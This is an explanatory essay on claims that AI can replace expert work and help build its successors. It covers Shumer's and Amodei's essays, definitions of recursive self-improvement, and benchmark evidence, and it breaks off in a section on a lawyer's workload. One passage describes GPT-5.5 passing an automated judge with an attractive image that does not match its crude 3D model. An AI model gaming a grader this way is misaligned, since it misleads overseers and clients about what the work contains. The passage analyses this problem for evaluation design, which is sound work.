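# Whether AI Can Replace Human Expertise in General, and Whether It Is Now Improving Its Own Successors

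## What exactly is being claimed?

Large language models are the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from very large amounts of text and write text or computer code on request. Companies now also sell them as agents, which carry out long jobs in many steps, running and correcting the code they write. In 2026 a wide public heard the claims that these systems can replace human experts in most work done on a computer and that they now help make their own successors. Both claims appear in *Something Big Is Happening* (2026), a roughly 5,000-word essay that Matt Shumer, who runs a company selling an AI writing assistant, posted on X in February. *Matt Shumer's viral blog about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers* (Kahn, 2026) reported more than 55 million views in a day. *AI Panic Ignores Important Evidence* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) put the count above 80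 million a week later, during a sell-off in software and finance shares.

### Shumer's two claims

Shumer (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, the shortened version that ran in Fortune, called AI "a general substitute for cognitive work". He argues that it is general because it gets better at everything at the same time, including whatever a displaced worker retrains for. In earlier waves of automation, factory workers could retrain for office jobs, and shop workers moved into logistics or services when the internet disrupted retail. Shumer lists law, finance, medicine, accounting and several other fields as affected, and repeats the AI industry's own estimate that this will take one to five years.

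Shumer's evidence comes mostly from his own work. He says he describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to a finished product, better than he would have built himself. The program writes tens of thousands of lines of code, opens the app, clicks through it and fixes what falls short before returning it to him. When he tests the result, it is "usually perfect". His most detailed example outside software is the managing partner of a large law firm, who uses AI for hours every day and likens it to having a team of associates on call. Shumer is a skilled user, and he has a stake in the matter because he invests in AI start-ups. He gives no count of failures, and his own examples are new apps, which don't have to work with old code or pass a compliance review.

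The second claim is that AI is now improving its own successors. In a passage quoted in mickmel's blog post *AI is improving itself*, Shumer says AI companies made their models good at code first because building AI takes a lot of code, and a model that codes well can help build a smarter one, which codes better still. As evidence, he quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on 5 February, which says the model "was instrumental in creating itself". According to the next sentence of the documentation, people on OpenAI's Codex team used early versions of the model to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results.

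Shumer's gloss, that the AI "helped build itself", is reasonable. Others made the claim stronger as they repeated it. TechRadar's *I tried to tell you about living in AI Time* (2026) described AIs that see a better way and pursue it "without human intervention", which OpenAI's two sentences do not support. mickmel, who had been waiting to see whether AI would be smart enough to improve itself, wrote "Now it can". Whether that is true depends entirely on what "improve itself" means.

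Critics mainly disputed the first claim. Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, expects AI to transform knowledge work by 2029 and concedes that Shumer may be "directionally right", but he doubts that progress in coding predicts much about other fields. Software can be tested automatically. Very bad code will not compile into a working program, and developers write unit tests to check that each part does what it should. A company can therefore train a model by having it write code, running these checks and rewarding success, without anyone grading the results by hand. Law and medicine have no equivalent tests, so AI companies pay lawyers, doctors and accountants for feedback on what good work looks like.

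Kahn also reports a result that counts against his argument. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks from many occupations, models that predate Shumer's essay already matched human experts across a wide range of tasks. He answers that expert graders agreed with one another only about 71 per cent of the time, and that OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with them 66 per cent of the time. He infers that an automatic check on professional work might be wrong a third of the time. That inference is loose, because the experts also disagreed with each other about 29 per cent of the time, so a disagreement with the automatic grader does not show that the grader erred. But the figures do suggest that "good" is hard to define in these fields, which is enough to support his main point.

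Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing sceptic of language models, complained to Kahn that Shumer offers no data showing that AI can code whole complex apps without errors. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, accept that AI has this capability but criticise Shumer's tone. Shumer opens by comparing the moment to February 2020, just before Covid, and they think this frightens the public and legislators away from a tool that could help them. They disagree with Shumer about how to respond, but don't dispute either of his claims.

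### Amodei's more careful version

Two weeks before Shumer, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, published *The adolescence of technology*, an essay with the same two ideas. His main subject was danger, and Fortune (2026) led with his warning that powerful AI may pose the most serious national security threat in a century. Amodei (2026) asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. He writes that AI this powerful could be one to two years away, but could also be considerably further off.

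Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlighted Amodei's central claim that AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years if exponential progress continues, meaning that some measure of capability keeps doubling at a regular interval. He says that continued progress "is not certain" but that a decade of evidence supports it. A critic can therefore challenge the forecast by disputing the trend. Though conditional, the conclusion is as sweeping as anything in Shumer. Amodei also extends it from ability to employment. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Why Humans Are Probably Not Headed for the Glue Factory* quotes him describing AI as "a general labor substitute".

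On the second idea, Amodei separates the present from the future more clearly. In a passage that Lockwood reproduces, he says the feedback loop between today's AI and the next generation is already "gathering steam month by month", and that the point where one generation "autonomously builds the next" may be one to two years off. Counting from January 2026, that means between early 2027 and early 2028. Amodei has as much commercial interest as Shumer, but he gives dates for his forecast.

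### Assistant, complement, substitute

A lawyer who reviews commercial contracts uses AI as an assistant when she gives it part of the work and checks the result. For example, the AI lists the clauses that could hurt her client, and she still reads the contract herself. Using AI this way does not by itself settle whether clients will want more or less of her work.

AI complements a lawyer if it makes her expertise more valuable, so that better AI raises the need for her. Cheap first readings of contracts might bring in small firms that never paid for contract advice, and each would still want a lawyer's judgement on the clauses that matter most. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026) quotes a description of such tools, which "render expertise more valuable by extending its efficacy and scope". AI is a substitute if more of it lowers the need for her, as when a client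 runs the contract through the software and signs without consulting her.

The same system can complement one person and substitute for another. Shumer's managing partner compares AI to a team of associates. If he is right, AI substitutes for the associates and complements the partner, at least until it can do most of his work too, which he expects to happen. So whether AI replaces lawyers may have no single answer even within one firm. For this reason, Autor and Thompson (2026) centre their framework in *Beyond Job Displacement* on value. They expect AI to change what expertise is worth, and they treat everything from gradual automation to the complete obsolescence of human labour as scenarios to think through.

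A stricter test for full substitution is whether adding a person to the process still improves the output. Daigle's *Don't trust the robots, even if they won't steal your job* takes this test from the writer David Oks. An AI that beats the lawyer at every task has an absolute advantage over her. Keeping her may still be worthwhile, because she catches some errors or because computing time is scarce and better used for other work. Economists call this comparative advantage. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* illustrates it with a master who outdoes his apprentice at every task but still gains by leaving him the bobbin winding, because an hour of the apprentice's time would otherwise produce less than an hour of the master's. Shumer's four-hour absences are evidence of absolute advantage. They do not show that a person adds nothing, and in his own account a person still chose the app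 and tested it at the end.

A task is one piece of work with a result, such as marking up a lease. A job is a set of tasks and responsibility for the whole. A lawyer who marks up a lease also finds out what the client really wants, decides which risks to accept, and answers for the advice if it goes wrong.

Capability is what a system can do when somebody sets it up properly and tests it, and use is the work that people and organisations give it. The spread of a technology into use is called diffusion. Shumer allows for a gap between capability and use in a part of his essay that got less attention. He thinks the capability for massive disruption could exist by the end of 2026, but that it will take time "to ripple through the economy" and that licensed accountability and regulation will slow it in some professions. Tawil, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, sorts forecasters partly by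 how long they think diffusion takes. The "alarmed" expect AI to substitute for a large portion of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade, while the "patient" expect it to displace some labour and complement other labour gradually.

### The measures

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train models, run experiments and run the finished product. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. If a new method gets the same result from half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Gains in either can improve models. A smarter researcher, human or AI, most directly improves efficiency, while adding compute requires chips, buildings and electricity.

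The time horizon is a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains how it is calculated. METR paid people to do a set of tasks, with an eight-hour limit and bonuses for speed or success. It took each task's length to be the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that very slow runs distort less. Models then attempted the same tasks. METR fits a curve of a model's success rate against task length, and the model's time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. The newsletter Understanding AI gives estimates of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

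These figures are easy to misread. Twelve hours is how long the work takes a skilled human, and the model may need far less time. The model also fails half the time on tasks of that length. Marcus complained that Shumer left this out, along with METR's separate figures for 80 per cent success. The recent values are also rough. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test contains few tasks that long. The tasks are mostly software, and *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* discusses how they differ from real-world work. METR's researchers discussed these differences in their paper, but later readers often overlooked them.

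The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, into one score per model. A combined score is useful because benchmarks go out of date as models approach full marks, and no single one covers the whole period. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so models that took different tests can be compared on one scale. The points have no natural unit, so the useful information is in the gaps between models and how fast scores rise. The index is a single number, so it cannot show whether AI "gets better at everything simultaneously". A model could gain ten points mostly by improving at mathematics and code.

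### Three meanings of recursive self-improvement

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing, set out the classic version of this idea in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* credits both Turing and Good with the broader idea that AI would speed up AI research by helping with it.

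Good's argument starts from a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything, and it doesn't measure the value of partial help, such as the help OpenAI's team got from Codex. It also doesn't specify how much better each new machine would be. If each generation's gain is half the previous one, the gains are 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, and their sum never exceeds 2. Machines would then keep designing better machines forever without an intelligence explosion.

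Authors today use "recursive self-improvement" and similar terms for at least three different things, and they seldom say which they mean. The loosest meaning covers any case in which a technology helps to improve itself. Shumer's statement that AI can now "meaningfully contribute to its own improvement" requires only this. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) sets a similarly low bar when it defines the singularity as the moment machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. OpenAI met this standard in February. The first engineer who used a computer to design a better chip arguably met it too, which suggests that the standard is too low to be very informative.

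Other authors mean the full automation of AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces new models. Amodei's "autonomously builds the next" refers to this, as does the last stage in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, where agents build and train models themselves. Anthropic calls that stage "closing the loop" and dates it "20XX?". It places today at the stage where agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents.

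The most demanding meaning is self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up with no growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* recounts that OpenAI's safety framework warned of this in 2023, describing a model that "improves itself, which makes the system more capable of more improvements". The article also gives researcher Tom Davidson's argument for taking the possibility seriously, which is that perhaps only "double digits" of top people drive the biggest innovations today, while a company could run thousands or millions of copies of an automated researcher.

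Full automation does not guarantee acceleration. A laboratory with no human researchers could still advance at a steady or slowing pace if discoveries got harder to find or experiments had to wait for compute. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, reported in July that companies that see the breakthrough approaching were raising hundreds of millions in capital, so investors have reason to ask whether a company means full automation or acceleration.

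### The five links

Taken whole, the claim that AI can replace human expertise and is now improving its own successors is a chain of five.

1. **AI performs expert tasks across fields.** This could hold for code and mathematics and fail where nobody can check the answer cheaply.
2. **Performing the tasks replaces the expert.** This fails if the job contains more than its tasks, or if a person working with AI still does better than AI alone.
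3. **Organisations adopt it.** A hospital or bank may leave a capable system unused for years because of liability, old software or regulation.
4. **AI does AI research.** Writing a laboratory's code is part of this, and choosing which experiments deserve the compute is another part.
5. **The gains feed on themselves.** This requires each improvement in AI to make the next one come faster, by enough to outrun the growing difficulty of finding it.

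Each link can hold or fail separately. AI could come to do nearly all AI research while lawyers and doctors keep their jobs, because AI research is mostly code and numbers and its employers are the most willing adopters. Or organisations could adopt AI everywhere as a complement to experts, in which case the third link would hold but the second would fail. The fifth could fail while the other four hold, and then AI would replace a great many experts at a pace set by ordinary investment in chips and staff. Shumer's four-hour absences are relevant to the first link, in software, and OpenAI's sentence about Codex is relevant to part of the fourth.

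## How much expert work can AI do, and does it improve at everything at once?

The first step in the argument, that AI performs expert tasks across fields, is the easiest to test. Researchers can give a model and a professional the same work and have experts in the field compare the results. Three groups have done something close to this since autumn 2025, and in February 2026 the best scores on their tests were 74, 30 and 4 per cent. Most of that spread comes from the work each group chose and what it counted as success.

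### Tests on paid work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on office work. It covers the 44 mostly digital occupations with the largest total wage bills in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often some reference files, and the professional's finished work. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a prospective client's quote from a spreadsheet of prices, and has to look up the World Health Organization standards that the quote must meet.

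Other experts from the same occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, which took over an hour per comparison. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally named itself. At launch, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work the graders rated as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 per cent by February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham's review for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026).

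GPT-5.2 Pro's 74 per cent consists of 60 per cent wins and 14 per cent ties. With the same share of ties, a second professional exactly as good as the first would score 57 per cent, because he would win and lose equally often. Opus 4.1 was therefore somewhat below the human standard. GPT-5.2 Pro was clearly above it, with more than two wins for every loss, which is a strong result for such a broad test. OpenAI's launch posts later reported combined wins and ties of about 83 per cent for GPT-5.4, in March 2026, and then about 85 per cent for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its flagship model of September 2026, reports dozens of scores, but none for GDPval.

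The Remote Labor Index (RLI), built by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI, uses whole commissions. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected most of the 240 projects by paying freelancers on the platform Upwork for work they had already done for clients. Each project includes the brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took over 100 hours, which raises the averages to 29 hours and $633. One brief asks for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. Another asks for an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a particular list of instruments.

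Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. At launch in October 2025, the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, had a rate of 2.5 per cent. Eight months later, Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI, who worked on the index, said in *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (Dunham, 2026) that scores were "still in this very low region", with the leader at 4.17 per cent.

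The record rose within weeks. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put GPT-5.5 at 6.3 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3 per cent and Claude Fable 5 at 15.8 per cent. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave the new record as 16.1 per cent. The difference doesn't matter, because 15.8 per cent is fewer than 40 projects and the sampling error alone is about five points in either direction. The leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* has no entry for GPT-6 Astra or for Fable 5's successor, so the best agents of late 2026 may well do better.

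Some of the rise came from better test conditions. The Center for AI Safety now runs each model in its maker's own coding agent, on a computer with more than 30 professional applications, for up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that inspects the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. It raised the spending limit from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. That is not far below the $200 that the median client paid a person. Because the conditions changed, the fairest comparison is among the three new models, and Fable 5 still passed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8.

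The jump also shows that agents can improve before their pass rate rises. Mazeika and colleagues had evaluators compare the agents' work with one another's as well as with the freelancers', and newer models generally did better than older ones even though nearly all of them failed nearly every project. If an agent's videos improve from unusable to almost acceptable, its automation rate stays the same because a client still wouldn't accept them. Sehwag advised employers to base decisions on the evidence they can see rather than on projections, but the evidence from this index was out of date about a month later.

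Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with expert-made data, built APEX-Agents to test AI agents on work from highly paid professions. Its 480 tasks come from investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers, and each takes an expert about two hours. In one task, the agent must work out what shareholders would receive if a company became a real estate investment trust. In another, it must decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European privacy law. The agent has to find what it needs in folders that also hold duplicate files, half-finished projects and papers on unrelated clients. A language model checks each answer against a list of facts it should contain.

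Claude Opus 4.6 led with 30 per cent in February 2026. Brand and Burnham point out that the tasks' makers refined them, partly with language models, to make them harder for AI, and that nobody knows how different this made them from ordinary work. A lawyer's normal week might include many easier tasks, in which case 30 per cent understates what the model could do for her.

More recent tests of agents on business tasks show rapid gains, but the size of the gain depends heavily on how the test is set up. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a business-workflow benchmark from the software company Zapier, against 18.1 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models independently, runs its own implementation, AutomationBench-AA, on which the same two models scored 69 and 60 per cent. The new model's score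 was more than double its predecessor's in OpenAI's results but only modestly higher in Artificial Analysis's.

### Why whole projects are harder

The evidence suggests that project length does not explain the gap between GDPval and the RLI, even though the RLI's freelance projects take about four times as long on average. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the RLI projects by how long they had taken a person, the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. Current models finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly.

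The kind of work matters more. GDPval tasks mostly end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The RLI leans towards 3D models, video, audio and design, partly because Mazeika and colleagues needed work that evaluators could judge by looking or listening in a web browser. Models are generally weaker at these than at text. If the RLI had included only written reports, the automation rate would have been higher, because agents already wrote reports well in 2025.

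One bad part can also spoil a whole project. Sehwag told Dunham that agents "can complete parts of the tasks" but not the whole reliably, and gave the example of a window that looks beautiful but has the wrong dimensions. If a project has ten parts and an agent has a 90 per cent chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, it will get all ten right only 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). At 99 per cent per part, that rises to 90 per cent. A modest gain in reliability on each part can therefore greatly increase the number of projects completed correctly, which may partly explain what happened in mid-2026.

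People catch mistakes by checking their work, and agents were bad at this. In the 2025 results, 36 per cent of the AI's submissions were incomplete and 18 per cent had corrupted files. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, an error anyone who opened the file would have noticed. But finding what is wrong with a 3D model or a video project requires operating professional software, which was among the agents' weakest skills. Adding a critic agent improved results, which is consistent with poor checking being part of the problem.

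Both tests, however, leave out parts of a real job. RLI briefs, like GDPval's, contain all the information the worker needs, and the agent gets one attempt and cannot ask the client to clarify. Mazeika and colleagues excluded tutoring, project management and other work that depends on dealing with people from the RLI. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval when the request left out some of the context, as office requests usually do. The RLI's lower scores therefore reflect how hard it is to finish a well-described piece of work to a client's satisfaction, which is only part of the difficulty of a job.

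The human judgements behind these scores have weaknesses too. RLI evaluators agreed with one another 94.4 per cent of the time in 2025, compared with 71 per cent for GDPval's experts, but the RLI evaluators were rejecting almost everything. Two people who each rejected 97 per cent of submissions at random would agree about 94 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the AI's work improved, and their evaluators spent only 11 minutes on each decision.

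### Long tasks and reliable tasks

METR approaches the same question by measuring how often models succeed at tasks of different lengths. Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours, which means it fails half the time on tasks of that length. Most employers would not accept that failure rate, so METR also calculates the task length at which a model succeeds on 80 per cent of attempts.

METR's original paper put the 50 per cent horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, at about an hour and its 80 per cent horizon at only about 15 minutes. The odds of success are therefore 4 to 1 at 15 minutes and 1 to 1 at an hour. METR's curve lowers the odds by the same factor each time a task doubles in length, so here they halve with each doubling. The model would succeed at about two-thirds of half-hour tasks and one-third of two-hour tasks. Extended to shorter tasks,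 the curve gives a 90 per cent horizon of under 7 minutes and a 99 per cent horizon of about 36 seconds. The last figure is an extrapolation and deserves little trust, but it shows why a model that can do an hour's work can't necessarily be left alone for an hour.

The relevant horizon depends on how hard it is to detect a failure. A 50 per cent success rate may be good enough for a programmer whose tests catch a bad result in seconds, because she can run the model again. Even 80 per cent is too low for a client who may not learn for years that his contract is missing a clause, unless a lawyer reads the contract first.

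The longest horizons have become hard to measure because too few tasks are hard enough for the strongest models. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50 per cent of the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails and many that it completes. There are few tasks of 12 hours or more, so a handful of lucky or unlucky results moves the estimate a long way, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide. The problem gets worse as models get stronger. New tasks are expensive because they require paying skilled people to spend days on each, and METR's timed human runs stopped at eight hours. The 80 per cent horizon falls at shorter lengths, where there are more tasks, so it should remain measurable for longer.

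A model's METR horizon can also be estimated indirectly from its results on other tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, converts its general capability scores into METR horizons in minutes with the formula e^(3.69 × score − 4.58). GPT-4's score of 1.60 gives just under 4 minutes, and GPT-5's 2.65 gives about 3 hours, both close to METR's own values. Extending the paper's trend to October 2028 gives a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks, assuming the formula still holds far beyond the models used to fit it.

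Another limit of time horizons is that they make sense only where longer tasks are harder for the model. That is true of software tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found that it isn't true of the freelance projects in the RLI. A 12-hour horizon in coding is therefore no reason to expect success on a 12-hour animation project.

### Do the scores rise together?

Shumer claimed that AI is a general substitute, which improves at everything at once and so can also do whatever work displaced workers retrain for. Mazeika and colleagues make a more careful version of the argument. Electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, but those people could move to work that calculators couldn't do, because calculators lacked their general mental skills. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI that could do all current remote work would probably have skills general enough to do new jobs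 as they appeared. Whether today's models are progressing towards that level depends partly on whether progress in one kind of work brings progress in others.

Ho and colleagues provide the best statistical evidence that it does. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and tried to explain them all with one capability number per model. The predicted score is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

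where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100 per cent. When capability equals difficulty the model scores 50 per cent. With a slope of 1, it scores 73 per cent when it is one unit above the difficulty and 88 per cent when it is two units above. The formula contains no dates and no measure of a model's size, so nothing in it forces later models to come out ahead.

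On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single number accounts for 81 per cent of the variation on average. It also predicts METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit), although METR collected and timed the tasks behind them separately. Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for a comparison, the median R² was 0.62. A model's results on a mixture of other tests therefore usually predict its time horizon better than its result on any one of them.

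This is good evidence that scores rise together, but weaker evidence that a single ability underlies them. Newer models have had more compute, more data and better training than older ones, so most of their scores would rise even if the skills were unrelated, just as children's shoe sizes and vocabularies both grow with age. A developer might also improve code and mathematics separately in the same year. The 38 benchmarks are also a selection of tasks that researchers knew how to score, so they leave out much of what a manager or a nurse does.

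In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI improves at labour-market tasks in "crashing waves", abruptly and in a few kinds of task, or in a "rising tide", gradually and across many. They collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers on more than 6,000 written tasks based on the US government's catalogue of occupations, and found little sign of crashing waves. They chose text tasks that a language model could at least attempt, so the result covers the part of the economy where a rising tide was most likely. Even so, it contradicts the idea that AI is improving only in code and mathematics.

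### Where progress is uneven

Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot fully describe a model. When they used a single number to predict benchmark scores, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the reverse pattern. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that companies train for different strengths.

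The recent model GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of expert work and worse on another. Artificial Analysis found that Astra scored about 90 points higher on AA-Briefcase, which tests multi-week projects with thousands of source files, but about 45 points lower on GDPval-AA v2, the company's adaptation of OpenAI's test. Both scores are Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. On the usual scale, a judge comparing the two models' work would prefer Astra's about 63 per cent of the time on AA-Briefcase and about 44 per cent of the time on GDPval-AA. Artificial Analysis noticed that Astra took 24 steps on the GDPval tasks, against 45 for Sol, so the lower score may come from doing less work on each task rather than from a loss of ability. GDPval-AA compares models only with each other, so the drop does not mean that Astra is worse than a human professional.

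Averages can hide this kind of unevenness. Artificial Analysis reports that Astra gained 6 points over its predecessor on the company's overall Intelligence Index. OpenAI's table shows a gain of 0.3 points for the same model on version 4.1.1 of that index, which used a different mix of tests.

The usual explanation for uneven progress, which Kahn also gave, is that companies can train a model most easily where a computer can check the answer. OpenAI's published scores allow a rough test of this explanation.

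| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench (working out how a program functions without its source code) | 55.9% | 88.0% | 32.1 |
| ExploitBench (turning known software flaws into working attacks) | 78.5% | 100.0% | 21.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 37.3% | 57.9% | 20.6 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% | 14.6 |
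| OpenAI's internal data science tasks | 30.5% | 40.9% | 10.4 |
| HealthBench Professional (health) | 60.5% | 63.4% | 2.9 |
| OpenAI's internal design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% | 2.6 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 1.4 |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% | 0.4 |

The pattern roughly fits Kahn's explanation. An attack either works or doesn't, and a FrontierMath answer is either right or wrong, while health advice and design call for judgement. DeepSWE is an exception, because the gain there was tiny even though software is supposed to be the easiest thing to check. Points on different tests also aren't equivalent, and OpenAI chose which results to publish, so the table supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

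The Center for AI Safety's attempt to automate its own grading shows why training is harder where judgement is involved. The Center built an AI judge that opened both pieces of work and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. After the researchers tuned it on older models, the judge passed about 3 per cent of those models' work, as the human evaluators had. But it then passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, while the humans had passed 6.25 per cent and 8.33 per cent respectively. The judge still ranked the models in about the right order.

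One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how such a judge can go wrong. The client wanted a floor plan and a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced a crude, untextured 3D model and then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that was not based on it. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this. Rewarding an AI model whenever an automatic judge approved would teach it to make more pictures like that one.

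Weak spots can still disappear quickly. On a test of reading printed string-quartet scores, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19 out of 1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.84. AI's current weaknesses are therefore a poor guide to what will be safe from it in two years, though for now a firm cannot assume that a model that writes excellent code will also produce a usable floor plan. A related worry is that AI could improve at AI research without improving much at other valuable work, a possibility that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) builds into its model.

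### Tacit knowledge and learning on the job

Some critics think the tests above miss what makes an experienced worker valuable. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in the 1960s that people know more than they can tell. An editor, for example, may see at once that a chapter is in the wrong order but be unable to state the rule she used. This is called tacit knowledge, and much of it is specific to a workplace, such as knowing which client says yes but means no. Patwardhan and colleagues deliberately excluded tasks from GDPval if they required private data, a company's own software, conversation with coworkers or a lot of tacit knowledge.

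The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known version of this argument about language models in June 2025, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He had spent many hours trying to get models to help with his production work, such as rewriting transcripts, and found them passable but unable to improve. A new employee might also be mediocre in the first week, but she would see which edits he rejected, work out why, and be much more useful after six months. The model starts each session without having learned from the last. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next beginner written notes on what went wrong. Patel thinks companies that make little use of AI are often responding sensibly to this limitation.

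One reply is that tacit knowledge is hard to write down as rules, but language models don't learn from rules. They picked up some of the skill of ordering a chapter from millions of examples, without anyone defining a well-ordered chapter for them. AI companies also pay professionals to correct their models' work, so each new release has in a sense had more practice. This answers Polanyi's point better than Patel's, because a model may learn what editors in general would do without learning what a particular editor's boss wants.

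A more direct reply is that a model can learn within a long session and keep notes between sessions. ARC-AGI-3 tests learning within a session by putting an AI into unfamiliar games with no instructions, so that it has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that every leading model scored below 1 per cent when the test came out. Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the standard conditions, and 99.9 per cent with an adapter made for OpenAI's models that preserves its hidden reasoning from one step to the next.

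Those results weaken the claim that models can't learn anything new after training. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a leading model has worked out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. But the gap between the two scores also supports Patel, because it shows how much worse a model performs when it can't keep what it has learned.

OpenAI has been working on this problem. When a long coding session filled the model's working memory, the software used to summarize the session, which OpenAI acknowledges could drop details such as why an earlier fix had failed. Astra can instead keep notes and search the full record of its earlier work, though this feature was experimental at launch. It should help with anything the model can write down, such as a client's preferred format or the reason for an odd line of code.

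The main disagreement is over whether notes are enough. If most of what an employee learns in six months could go into a good handover document, a model with searchable notes should pick up much of it, and every copy of the model could read the same document. If most of it has to be learned through practice, like playing the saxophone, notes won't be enough and the model itself would have to change. AA-Briefcase comes closer to testing this than the others, because its tasks build on one another and involve thousands of files, but all the files are available from the start. None of these tests measures whether a model gets better at a job over six months in the same workplace.

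## If AI can do most of an expert's tasks, is the expert replaced?

In May 2026, Amodei remarked at an Anthropic event for the finance industry that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, describes two ways this could go for a lawyer. She might spend less time on routine documents and more on her client's aims and strategy, and the better, cheaper service might attract more clients. Or there might be less legal work and fewer lawyers doing it. The outcome depends on how the tasks in her job fit together, who else can do the tasks that remain, and how much more legal work people buy when it gets cheaper.

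### The arithmetic of the last tenth

Suppose the lawyer spends nine hours on reading, research and drafting for each commercial lease, and one hour deciding with the client which risks to accept. She finishes four leases in a 40-hour week. If AI makes the reading, research and drafting ten times faster, that work takes her 54 minutes. The client conversation still takes an hour, so each lease takes 1.9 hours and she finishes about 21 a week, roughly 5.3 times as many as before.

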